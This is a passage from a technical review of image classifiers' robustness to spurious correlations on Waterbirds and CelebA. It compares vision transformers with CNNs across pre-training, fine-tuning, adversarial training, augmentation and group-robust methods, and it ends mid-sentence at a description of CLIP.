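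The effect of model size also depended on the pre-training data. The largest model in each family had the best worst-group accuracy when pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, but never when pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, where some of the differences were tiny. The ImageNet-1k result fits Sagawa and colleagues' explanation that large networks can memorise the exceptions instead of learning the core feature. All the models in the table fitted every training image, so they had the capacity to do this. Ghosal and Li conclude that large-scale pre-training can counteract this tendency.

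ViTs and BiTs trained from scratch on Waterbirds also labelled every training image correctly, but they failed almost completely on the worst group. The published worst-group accuracies range from 0.01 to 0.1. These may be proportions (1% to 10%), because the lowest values, read as percentages, would be smaller than the contribution of a single image in any test group. The accuracies are very low under either reading. The best model, ViT-B/16, had an average accuracy of only 72.9%, below the 78% that a classifier would score by always answering "landbird".

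Pre-training might help partly because it teaches a model about birds. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that ImageNet-21k's classes include many of the bird types in Waterbirds. A model that can already tell an albatross from a crow needs the background less. On CelebA, where ImageNet classes are less relevant, pre-training on ImageNet-21k instead of ImageNet-1k raised DeiT-III-Base from 87.2% to 93.7% and the largest BiT only from 88.3% to 89.8%. These gains are smaller than on Waterbirds, but the ImageNet-1k scores were already high.

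A later experiment is consistent with these results. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, a base-size ViT with standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% after pre-training on ImageNet-1k and 69.9% after pre-training on ImageNet-21k.

### The training recipe

In the preprint, Ghosal, Ming and Li had judged transformers with little pre-training data more harshly. For the ImageNet-1k comparison, they used the original DeiT, which has the same architecture as ViT. DeiT-B/16 scored 44.6% on the worst group of Waterbirds, while the largest BiT scored 60.3%. The two smaller DeiTs scored 46.7% and 41.8%, also well below the BiTs. They suggested that the transformer architecture itself is prone to picking up spurious correlations when pre-training data are limited.

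The journal's result for DeiT-III-Base, 69.6%, makes that explanation doubtful. DeiT-III-Base is almost the same network as DeiT-B/16 and was also pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, yet it scored 25 points higher and beat all the CNNs in the table. The two models differ mainly in how they were trained, so the low scores in the preprint can't be an unavoidable result of the architecture.

The pre-training recipe also matters with ImageNet-21k. ViT-B/16 scored 89.3%, about 7 points more than DeiT-III-Base (82.5%), and ViT-S/16 scored 85.5%, about 9 points more than DeiT-III-Small (76.2%), although the networks in each pair are nearly the same. These gaps are about as large as ViT-B/16's lead over the largest BiT. BiT also had its own pre-training recipe, so we can't tell from the original comparison how much of that lead came from the transformer design.

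On CelebA, by contrast, the two versions rank the models differently mainly because the CNN scores were revised. In the preprint, the two smaller BiTs pre-trained on ImageNet-1k had worst-group accuracies of 90.2% and 90.9%, above every DeiT. In the journal, the same two models score 84.9% and 83.1%, below every DeiT-III. The transformers' scores barely changed, ranging from 85.7% to 88.0% in the preprint and from 85.8% to 87.2% in the journal. The revision also removed an exception to the benefit of pre-training data, since the smallest BiT had scored 3 points lower with ImageNet-21k than with ImageNet-1k in the preprint.

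### A transformer designed to withstand corruption

The Robust Vision Transformer (RVT) allows a more direct test of whether the two kinds of robustness go together. Mao and colleagues designed it in 2022 to handle corruptions, adversarial attacks and unfamiliar kinds of images better than an ordinary ViT. If those abilities carried over to spurious correlations, RVT should do well on Waterbirds.

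After pre-training on ImageNet-1k, RVT-Base scored 66.5% on the worst group, RVT-Small 67.8%, and RVT-Tiny 48.2%. Ghosal and Li call these results poor and take them as a sign that the RVT lacks robustness to spurious correlations despite its design. They add that it was still more robust than the plain ViT pre-trained at the same scale.

Whether that last remark holds depends on which plain ViT is used for comparison. RVT-Base scored 22 points higher than the preprint's DeiT-B/16 but 3 points lower than DeiT-III-Base. At the small size, the RVT scored about 3 points higher than DeiT-III. The RVT also did about as well as a ConvNeXt of similar size, at 66.1%, and better than the Pyramid Vision Transformers, which have no such special design and scored at most 57.5%.

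The RVT's design for withstanding corruption did not protect it from the bias in Waterbirds, where it still mislabeled a third of the worst group. This supports the claim that robustness to distribution shift and perturbation does not guarantee robustness to spurious correlations, but it doesn't show that the two are unrelated. The RVT did no worse than most other models with the same pre-training data. Ghosal and Li also did not test the fine-tuned models on corrupted images, which would have shown whether the more corruption-resistant ones relied less on backgrounds. They did not test an RVT pre-trained on ImageNet-21k either, although that pre-training had helped Swin, DeiT-III, BiT and ConvNeXt.

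### Fewer counterexamples

Ghosal and Li attribute the ViTs' advantage to their ability to learn from the few training images that break the correlation. To test this, they removed up to 90% of the 56 waterbirds on land, leaving five, and fine-tuned ViT-S/16 and the smallest BiT on the rest of the data. Both models did worse with fewer of these images, but the ViT had higher worst-group accuracy at every step. The BiT declined faster and was close to chance when five were left.

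This fits their explanation, but the ViT was already 10 points ahead with all 56 images. It may have had better features for recognising birds, in which case it would need fewer examples of any kind. The experiment also used only one model from each family.

In another experiment, they shrank all four groups together, so that the correlation stayed at about 95%. A quarter of the training set contained 13 waterbirds on land, and a tenth contained five. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k.

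| Model | Full training set | One quarter | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III-Base | 82.5 | 71.7 | 60.6 |
| DeiT-III-Medium | 80.8 | 67.2 | 58.3 |
| DeiT-III-Small | 76.2 | 63.7 | 54.9 |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 80.5 | 62.1 | 52.2 |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 77.5 | 65.2 | 53.4 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 75.1 | 63.1 | 49.3 |

Every model lost more than 20 points when trained on a tenth of the data instead of the full set, although the background was as misleading as before. The harm a correlation does therefore depends on the number of counterexamples as well as the correlation's strength, and perhaps also on the total number of birds from which a model can learn the core feature. Average accuracy fell by much less, for example from 95.7% to 86.0% for DeiT-III-Base.

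The transformers' advantage in this table is small. The similarly sized DeiT-III-Small and smallest BiT differ by about 1 point with the full set or a quarter of it, and by 6 points with a tenth. DeiT-III-Base has a clearer lead over the largest BiT on the smaller sets. If transformers in general learned much more from counterexamples than CNNs do, the differences should have been larger and more consistent.

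### Are the pre-trained features enough?

ViTs' robustness could also come from features learned in pre-training. Ghosal and Li examined this with linear probing, which freezes the pre-trained network and trains only a new last layer on the Waterbirds training set. The table compares the results with those of full fine-tuning, in per cent.

| Model | Probe, worst training group | Probe, worst test group | Fine-tuned, worst test group |
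|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 80.3 | 68.3 | 89.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | 39.3 | 35.9 | 85.5 |
| ViT-Ti/16 | 13.2 | 0.1 | 71.7 |
| BiT-M-R50x3 | 100 | 68.3 | 80.5 |
| BiT-M-R101x1 | 98.2 | 64.9 | 77.5 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | 98.0 | 62.1 | 75.1 |

The ViTs had no advantage over the BiTs when the networks were frozen. The largest ViT and the largest BiT both scored 68.3%, and ViT-S/16 scored far below the BiT of similar size. Ghosal and Li conclude that the ViTs' robustness does not simply come from strong pre-trained features, and that the decisive step happens during fine-tuning.

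However, the probe learned from the same biased data as the fine-tuned models. Its low score may mean that the frozen features don't describe the birds well enough, or that they do but the last layer gave too much weight to the background. Geometric and statistical skew could cause the second problem, because both arise in linear classifiers. The probe also gets fewer features per image from ViT-S/16 (384) than from the smallest BiT (2,048), which helps explain why the BiT probes could fit nearly all the training images and the ViT probes could not.

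Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, describe a further reason why a probe may neglect useful features. Fitting a linear classifier usually involves a preference for small weights, and a feature that varies widely from image to image needs only a small weight to have a large effect. They write the sum of squared weights as

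$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the features along direction $k$, and $v_k$ is how strongly the classifier uses that direction once all directions have the same scale. If the background varies 25 times as much as the shape of the bird, using it to the same extent costs only one twenty-fifth as much. The probe then tends to prefer the background even if the features describe both equally well.

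Whitening removes this preference by transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. On features from a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds, it raised the probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points. Whitening adds no information about the birds and requires no group labels, so the original probe must have left useful information unused. The method depends on the spurious feature having the larger variance. This may not have held for a dataset of sentence pairs, where whitening brought no significant gain.

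How a probe is fitted can matter in other ways too. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), which studied frozen networks including a ViT, notes that some training algorithms find very different linear classifiers from the same features, and that some of these classifiers have higher worst-group accuracy.

Izmailov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that frozen features can contain the core information. They took a ResNet-50 pre-trained only on ImageNet-1k and fitted its last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, which removes the spurious correlation. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, close to that of the fine-tuned ViT-B/16. A large ConvNeXt with ImageNet-21k pre-training reached 94%. Both models are CNNs, so these results don't measure what the frozen ViTs contained, but they show how misleading a probe trained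 on biased data can be about the information in frozen features.

Fine-tuning can still improve the features. It raised the ResNet-50's score from 88.2% to 92.9% in the same test. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports a greater benefit, with features trained on the biased data working much better than frozen ImageNet features.

### What the attention maps show

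In both versions of the Ghosal study, the researchers argue that self-attention is important to the ViTs' robustness. Their evidence is a set of visualizations made with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch draws on every other patch. For each of the 576 patches in an image, the researchers marked in red the patches that received the most attention.

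In ViT-B/16, the red marks showing attention gathered on the bird's beak, claws and plumage, regardless of where in the image the attending patch was, including for a waterbird on land. In ViT-Ti/16, the marks fell on the bird when the background matched it, but on the background in images from the minority groups. ViT-B/16, whose attention stayed on the bird, also did better on the worst group.

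However, both models use self-attention, so comparing them can't show that self-attention made ViTs more robust than CNNs. Ghosal and Li also made heat maps for a BiT pre-trained on ImageNet-1k. Like ViT-Ti/16, it focused on the bird in majority images and on the background in a minority image. A CNN that did well on the worst group might also have focused on the bird, but Ghosal and Li show no heat maps for one.

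Attention weights also explain only part of how a model reaches its answer. A high weight shows that one patch's vector contributes a lot to another's, but not how the last layer uses the result. After the first layer, the vector for the beak's patch can already contain information about the forest around it. A few pictures also can't establish how often a pattern occurs.

Changing the model and observing the effect is more informative. In the preprint, Ghosal, Ming and Li stopped patches from attending to other patches beyond a set distance, but let the class token attend to all patches. ViT-B/16's worst-group accuracy and consistency fell as the limit tightened. At a distance of 2, it misclassified every image in the smallest group. They concluded that global attention played a crucial role.

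They applied this limit only at test time, to a model that had learned with unrestricted attention, so its accuracy might have fallen simply because the limit disrupted its normal processing. A fairer test would have trained the model with local attention from the start. Swin comes close to this, since it computes attention within windows rather than across the whole image. Swin-Base scored 87.5% after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, less than 2 points below ViT-B/16, so attention across the whole image from the first layer does not seem necessary. The journal version leaves out the masking experiment.

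*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) describes a more targeted intervention. For each model, it identifies the ten internal components most associated with location but not with the class of bird, and replaces each component's output with its average over Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose significantly in all the models tested, and average accuracy rose too. This is better evidence than an attention map that particular parts of a network carry the misleading information. The models had not been fine-tuned on Waterbirds, so this doesn't explain the results of the Ghosal study.

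### Fine-tuning settings and later retests

The ViTs and BiTs in the main experiment also differed in their fine-tuning. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, started at 0.03 for the ViTs and 0.003 for the BiTs. According to the preprint, ViT-B/16 trained for 2,000 steps, the smaller ViTs for 1,000 and the BiTs for 500. At 512 images per step, these are about 214, 107 and 53 passes through the training set.

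This could matter because, when Ghosal and Li fine-tuned ViT-S/16 for longer, its average test accuracy stopped rising after 30 passes, but its accuracy on minority images kept rising until about 50. Training for the BiTs stopped at roughly that point, with a much lower learning rate. They had already fitted all the training images, so more steps might have changed little, but nobody tested this.

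Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds, including ViTs and CNNs, with the same settings and saw no qualitative difference between the two families. Models with higher average accuracy generally also did better on the worst group, although many had worst-group accuracy near 20%. A large ConvNeXt reached 88.9% on the worst group, which they compared with Ghosal and colleagues' 89.3% for ViT-B/16. Shared settings do not guarantee a fair comparison, and Izmailov and colleagues say that theirs were poor for some of the ViTs.

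Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, instead tuned each model's settings separately. They compared eight networks with 20 to 30 million parameters, all pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, trying the same twelve combinations of learning rate and weight penalty on each and averaging the results over 16 runs. They mainly studied privacy, and their method required training each model on a random half of the data, which contained only 28 waterbirds on land. They also stopped training before the models had fitted every image.

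| Model | Type | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Transformer | 52.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2-T | CNN | 51.9% |
| DeiT-III-S | Transformer | 51.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | CNN | 47.7% |
| ViT-S | Transformer | 43.7% |
| Hiera-T | Transformer | 43.6% |
| BiT-S | CNN | 42.4% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 34.4% |

The best transformer and the best CNN performed equally well, and both families included strong and weak models. On CelebA, Swin-T and ConvNeXt V2-T were again almost equal, at 44.6% and 44.8%. Zhang, Pang and Mauw conclude that ViTs are not more robust to spurious correlations than CNNs in a fair comparison.

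They also question the Ghosal study's methods because their DeiT scored 4.7 points higher than the one in that study. But the lower figure, 46.7%, is for the original DeiT-S in the preprint, while their model was a DeiT-III. The journal's figure for DeiT-III-Small is 65.1%, well above theirs, as expected for a model trained on twice as much data. Surprisingly, Swin-Tiny scored higher with half the training set after the search for better settings (52.1%) than with the full set in the journal (50.7%). The low ImageNet-1k scores for Swin may therefore partly reflect unsuitable fine-tuning.

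This retest covers only small models with ImageNet-1k pre-training, for which the journal version also found no consistent advantage for transformers. The claim that ViTs do better after pre-training on ImageNet-21k has not yet been retested with settings tuned for both families. Scores also vary widely between studies. In *Let Samples Speak* (2025), a small ViT with standard training reached 67.1% on the worst group of Waterbirds, 18 points lower than ViT-S/16 in the Ghosal study.

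## Does improving one kind of robustness improve the other?

The Robust Vision Transformer and competing models differ in many ways, so comparing them gives little evidence about whether one kind of robustness causes the other. A more direct test is to change a model's training to improve one kind, then measure the other. Some training changes improve both, but several improve one and leave the other unchanged or make it worse.

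### Why an attack can make spurious features useful

Adversarial training makes a model harder to fool with tiny pixel changes, but Moayeri and colleagues showed that it can also make the model depend more on spurious features.

They started with linear regression, where a model predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum of features, $\langle x, \theta \rangle$. Only the core features determine $y$, but the spurious features correlate with them. An attacker may add a change $\delta$ to the features, up to a budget $\epsilon$, and training minimises the squared error after the worst such change. For a linear model, this worst error has a simple form. Let $r$ be the model's error on the unchanged features, and let the budget limit $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$, a measure of the size of the change. The squared error after the worst attack is then

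$$\left(|r| + \epsilon \lVert\theta\rVert_q\right)^2, \qquad \text{where } \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The attack increases every error by $\epsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_q$, which depends only on the size of the weights. A model can therefore reduce the damage by using smaller weights, and a second feature that carries much the same information can make this possible.

Suppose the bird feature always equals $y$ and the background feature usually does. A model could put a weight of 1 on the bird feature, or ½ on each. How much splitting the weight improves robustness to an attack depends on the norm used to measure the attack's size.

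| Norm of the attack | What the attacker's budget limits | Resulting penalty on the weights | Bird only (1, 0) | Shared (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Sum of the changes | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | Root of the sum of squared changes | Root of the sum of squared weights | 1 | 0.71 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Largest single change | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

A model that uses both the bird and the background gives the wrong output whenever the two conflict. With a large enough perturbation budget, though, the smaller penalty under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ outweighs these errors. The penalty is smaller because the attacker has to split the budget between the two features instead of using it all on the bird. Under $\ell_\infty$ the attacker can change every feature by the full amount at once, so using both features does not force this split.

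The exception under $\ell_\infty$ is a spurious feature with a larger scale. If the background feature took values three times as large as the bird feature, a weight of ⅓ on the background would contribute as much as a weight of 1 on the bird. Splitting the same total contribution equally between the two features would then reduce the penalty from 1 to ⅔.

Simulations with two core and three spurious features matched this account. Larger perturbation budgets moved more weight onto the spurious features under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, but under $\ell_\infty$ they did so only when those features had a larger scale. When Moayeri and colleagues then disrupted the spurious correlations in the test data, a model trained on all the features was consistently more vulnerable than one restricted to the core features. The analysis assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, which fits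 a bird and its background better than a bird and its colour.

### Adversarially trained networks

Moayeri and colleagues next examined twenty ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s adversarially trained on ImageNet, using $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ attacks with five perturbation budgets for each attack type. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, so they checked whether accuracy on shifted images fell by more than this drop alone would explain.

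On ImageNet-C, the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy was roughly the same for all the models. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects that people took in their own homes, the corresponding ratio was lower for the adversarially trained networks. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to backgrounds, since corruptions preserve the usual pairing of object and background and ObjectNet breaks it. But ObjectNet also shows objects from unusual angles, so it doesn't test the effect of backgrounds alone.

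ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds test reliance on backgrounds more specifically. The ResNet-50 trained against the strongest $\ell_2$ attacks lost 18.9% of its ImageNet-9 accuracy when random backgrounds replaced backgrounds of the right class, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 9.7%. For Waterbirds, the researchers trained only a new last layer, because full fine-tuning could have undone the adversarial robustness. They then measured the gap in accuracy between birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds.

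| Attack used in training | Models with a larger background gap than the standard network (ImageNet-9) | Models with a larger gap than the standard network (Waterbirds) |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

These networks may have needed the background more partly because they were worse at recognising objects. The ResNet-50 with the 18.9% drop classified only 56.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, against 75.8% for the standard one. But lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the $\ell_2$ models showed the effect much more often than their $\ell_\infty$ counterparts of similar accuracy, as the linear theory would suggest.

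Moayeri and colleagues gave a slight red tint to most images from five classes of CIFAR-10 and a green tint to most images from the other five, then trained ResNet-18s with standard training. When the test images had the same tints, a stronger correlation between tint and class made the networks more accurate, and accuracy rose up to four times as much under adversarial attack as on clean images. A network can therefore score well on adversarial robustness partly by relying on a spurious feature, as long as the test images preserve the correlation.

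All of these networks were CNNs, as were the other architectures on which Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven standard networks with adversarially trained counterparts, and three of the pairs were transformers. The average background gap on ImageNet-9 was 6 points for the standard networks and 7 for the adversarially trained ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. Average accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, so the gap grew somewhat more relative to accuracy. On this evidence, adversarial training doesn't reduce reliance on backgrounds, but the increase that Moayeri and colleagues found may not be general.

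### Counterexamples with weak attacks

In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (January 2026), Wang, Pan and Wang describe conditions under which adversarial perturbations make a classifier less dependent on a spurious feature. They use a simplified procedure that is easier to analyse than full adversarial training. They fit a linear classifier to clean data, use it to compute an attack on every training example, and fit a second classifier to the attacked data. They then test both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label.

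Small-budget $\ell_\infty$ perturbations improved accuracy on this test set when the spurious correlation was moderate. They could also improve it when the correlation was very strong, provided the core feature separated the classes more clearly than the spurious feature did. When the correlation was strong and the spurious feature separated the classes more clearly, both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations could reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from $\ell_2$ perturbations.

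A rough calculation suggests why a moderate correlation favours the core feature. Suppose each feature has a typical value of 1 in the direction it indicates, and the spurious feature indicates the right label in 75% of examples. The spurious feature's average support for the right label is then 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, compared with 1 for the core feature. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.01 subtracts 0.01 from both averages, which removes 2% of the spurious feature's support and 1% of the core feature's. If the spurious feature instead agreed with the label in 95% of examples and had a typical value of 2, its average support would be 1.8, and the same attack would remove only 0.6% of it. An $\ell_2$ attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it does more damage to whichever feature the first classifier used more, which is often the core feature.

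These results limit the trade-off to certain cases. They may also help explain the mixed results for the $\ell_\infty$ networks, including a few wide ResNets whose background gaps shrank, which Moayeri and colleagues could not explain. But Wang and colleagues tested only linear classifiers on artificial data. It is hard to measure how separable a bill or a forest is in real photographs, and therefore hard to predict which case applies to a given dataset.

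### Shape as a possible common cause

A stronger preference for shape over texture does not necessarily make a network more robust to misleading backgrounds or damage to fine detail, although it might be expected to help with both. The adversarially trained networks that Hesse and colleagues examined had an average shape bias of 0.72, compared with 0.29 for the standard networks. However, they depended on backgrounds no less than the standard networks did, and they retained slightly less of their accuracy on corrupted images (62% instead of 66%). The cue-conflict test used to measure shape bias compares only shape and texture, so a network can score highly on it and still use the background.

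The earlier paper *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) concluded that it does not. Training on stylized images can make a network more robust to corruption, but the paper attributes this to the strength of the augmentation, regardless of which cues the network uses, and considers shape bias mostly a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) found that networks with more shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise. So even within robustness to distribution shift and perturbation, an improvement on one test can accompany a loss on another.

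### Augmentation

Augmentation is one of the main ways to make a classifier more robust to corruption and occlusion. In an appendix, Ghosal and Li tested whether it also helps on Waterbirds. They fine-tuned the smallest BiT and DeiT-III-Small, both pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, with several augmentations:

- Mixup blends two training images and their labels.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels too.
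- RandAugment applies randomly chosen alterations, such as rotations and colour changes, and keeps the label.
- Random erasing blanks out a rectangle.

| Augmentation during fine-tuning | BiT-M-R50x1, worst group | DeiT-III-Small, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 75.1% | 76.2% |
| Mixup | 62.8% | 79.6% |
| CutMix | 40.8% | 77.6% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 52.1% | 76.6% |
| RandAugment | 78.7% | 81.2% |
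| Random erasing | 75.9% | 72.5% |

CutMix lowered the BiT's score by 34 points. A BiT pre-trained on ImageNet-1k fell further, from 63.6% to 20.7%. Yet CutMix was one of the two augmentations that Bai and colleagues used to make a ResNet-50 far more resistant to textured patches. The networks and training stages differ, but CutMix seems able to improve a CNN's performance on damaged images and worsen it on biased data.

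One plausible reason is that a CutMix rectangle can miss the bird. Forest cut from a landbird picture still contributes to a "landbird" label, which trains the network to treat forest as a sign of landbirds. Average accuracy also fell, from 92.1% to 85.4%, so 500 training steps may have been too few for the BiT to learn well from such pictures. DeiT-III was pre-trained with strong augmentation, which might explain why CutMix did not harm it.

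RandAugment raised the worst-group accuracy of both models, perhaps because constantly altering the training images makes each one harder to memorise. Random erasing barely changed the BiT's score and lowered DeiT-III's by almost 4 points, although it most closely resembles the occlusion tests and so might seem the best preparation for a missing or unhelpful background. Combining Mixup, CutMix, RandAugment and random colour changes also left DeiT-III slightly below its default score.

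Ghosal and Li do not report how much results varied between runs in these experiments. If the worst group is waterbirds on land, the standard error from its sample of 642 test images alone is about 1.7 points, so DeiT-III's small gain with CutMix could be due to chance. The BiT model's losses are far too large to be due to chance.

### Methods built for distribution shift

In OoD-Bench, Ye and colleagues compared fifteen training methods designed for shifted data with standard training. They used four datasets dominated by diversity shift (new features at test time) and three dominated by correlation shift (familiar features with a changed relation to the label). A method scored +1 on a dataset if its accuracy was above the error margin of standard training, −1 if below, and 0 otherwise. The table shows standard training and the five methods that beat it on either type of shift.

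| Method | Score, diversity shift | Average accuracy, diversity shift | Score, correlation shift | Average accuracy, correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0 | 70.5% | 0 | 63.1% |
| RSC | +2 | 71.1% | −1 | 61.4% |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7% | −1 | 68.5% |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4% | −2 | 62.0% |
| VREx | −1 | 70.0% | +1 | 71.7% |
| GroupDRO | −1 | 68.9% | +1 | 63.7% |

Every method that scored higher than standard training on one kind of shift scored lower on the other. This suggests a trade-off, though the scores are a crude measure. The error margin for standard training on PACS was 0.0, so a difference of a tenth of a point there counted as much as a difference of 20 points elsewhere. MMD, which pushes a network to produce similar features for images from different sources, scored higher than standard training under diversity shift and lower under correlation shift, but its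 average accuracy was lower under diversity shift and higher under correlation shift.

GroupDRO's +1 came entirely from Colored MNIST, where it reached 32.5%, compared with 29.9% for standard training. Its results on CelebA and NICO, which contain real photographs, were within the margin. No method beat standard training on both kinds of shift by either the scores or the averages, and this is the more secure finding. All the models were ResNet-18s except a small network for Colored MNIST, so the ranking might differ for ViTs.

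### GroupDRO and last-layer retraining

GroupDRO is the method for which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built Waterbirds. GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst, instead of the average over all images:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in g}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\ell$ for the loss on one image. In practice, training keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. A rule based on backgrounds then becomes very costly, since it gets two of the four groups entirely wrong. The method needs a group label for every training image. It also needs something to prevent memorisation, such as a strong penalty on large weights, because a network that has memorised all the exceptions has almost no loss left in any group.

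Last-layer retraining is simpler. It trains a network on the biased data as usual, freezes everything except the last layer, and refits that layer on a set with equal numbers of images from each group. This works when the network has learned to represent the bird but its last layer gives too much weight to the background.

Neither method trains the network on blurred or noisy images. GroupDRO optimizes only for the groups in the training data. If those groups contain only sharp photographs, a classifier that relies on the fine detail of a bill can do well even on the worst group. The invented bird classifier described earlier would be excellent by this standard because it is 97% accurate in every group on clean images, even though its accuracy is 60% under noise. Adding a group of blurred images would mean training the network on the corruption it is supposed to withstand. Last-layer retraining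 can only change how much weight each existing feature receives, so it cannot recover the shape of the bill if noise has erased it before the last layer.

These remedies could even make a model look less robust to noise, depending on which accuracy a researcher reports. If one of them turned the invented background classifier into the bird classifier, accuracy on noisy images with groups in the same proportions as the training set would fall by 26 points, while accuracy on the worst noisy group would rise by 50.

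### Accuracy on the line

We might also expect the two kinds of robustness to improve together, because better classifiers tend to do better on nearly everything. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy on new images from the training source (in-distribution accuracy) with accuracy on shifted images across more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to ViTs. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other on scales stretched near 0% and 100%, the models fell close to a straight line for many datasets. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data usually moved it along the line.

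The pattern has exceptions. It was weak for CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise and failed for Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue samples. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals had between about 50% and 95% accuracy on samples from a new hospital.

Hesse and colleagues found a similar tendency for backgrounds. They compared 326 ImageNet models on object focus, defined as one minus the background gap. Models with higher object focus tended to be more robust to corruption. But they also tended to be more accurate on ordinary photographs, so part of the connection may come from some models being better overall.

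The matched comparisons show that the two robustness measures do not always improve together. The table gives averages for standard models and for models with the same or a similar architecture but different training. Each robustness score is the share of its ordinary accuracy that a model retains. The unfamiliar styles include sketches, silhouettes and stylized pictures.

| Change from standard training | Corrupted images | Unfamiliar styles | Object focus |
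|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training without labels, then full fine-tuning (25 pairs) | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.93 → 0.95 |
| Training on images with text (24 pairs) | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.93 → 0.93 |

Pre-training without labels improved all three averages, although the gain on corrupted images was not statistically significant. Training on images with text greatly improved accuracy on unfamiliar styles, which on average matched accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it did not change how much the models relied on backgrounds. None of these models had been fine-tuned on data with a planted bias, so the figures measure only the reliance on backgrounds that they learned from general training.

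The relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy can reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) added wrong labels to a version of Colored MNIST and trained small networks until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones. The test images had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and class. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on the shifted test when few training labels were wrong, but worse when many were.

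The same reversal appeared in more than 400 CNNs trained on satellite images in which the type of site correlated with the region of the world. Each label had a 0.5 probability of being corrupted, which is far more noise than a carefully checked dataset would contain. Without label noise, the relation stayed positive despite the spurious correlation. It also stayed positive, though weaker, when the networks did not fit all the noisy labels. In these datasets, the reversal needed both a spurious correlation and memorised label noise.

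To fit a wrong label, a network has to use details that have nothing to do with the class, which Sanyal and colleagues call nuisance features. They proved, for a linear classifier, that many small weights on such features can add up. Suppose the classifier uses $n$ nuisance features, with weights between $\tau$ and $M$ in size. A shift moves each feature at random with spread $\sigma$, and on average pushes against the weights with strength $\gamma$. If no example has a score above $C$, and $C$ is at most $n\tau\gamma$, then the shift turns a positive answer into a negative one with a probability of at least

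$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}$$

With $\tau = M = \sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $C = 10$, this minimum is 39% for 100 nuisance features and 99.8% for 400. A spurious feature can effectively increase the number of nuisance features, because a network that relies on an easy cue such as colour may treat the harder core features as irrelevant and use them only for memorising.

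In the linear simulations, more training data raised in-distribution accuracy at every level of label noise. But when some labels were wrong, it lowered accuracy on shifted data, because a larger dataset with the same error rate contains more wrong labels for the model to memorise.

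## Do larger models and more pre-training data remove the problem?

The models in the main Waterbirds comparison were pre-trained on at most about 14 million pictures. Many newer models are pre-trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web, which should help. Even if most gulls in these pictures appear by the sea, a larger collection contains more exceptions, such as gulls on rooftops and in car parks. The experiments with smaller versions of Waterbirds suggest that the number of exceptions matters even when the strength of the correlation stays the same.

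Collecting more images from the web does not remove a correlation that holds across the whole web. A larger network may get better at recognising both birds and their backgrounds.

### Web-scale models on the shift tests

Many of the newer models follow CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures with their captions. CLIP has an image encoder $\phi_I$, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder $\phi_T$, which does the same for text. Training pulls each picture's vector towards that of its own caption. The result is a vision-language model, which can classify pictures without any fine-tuning. The user writes a short description $t_c$ of each class $c$, such as "a photo of a gull", and the model picks the class whose description is most similar to the picture $x$:

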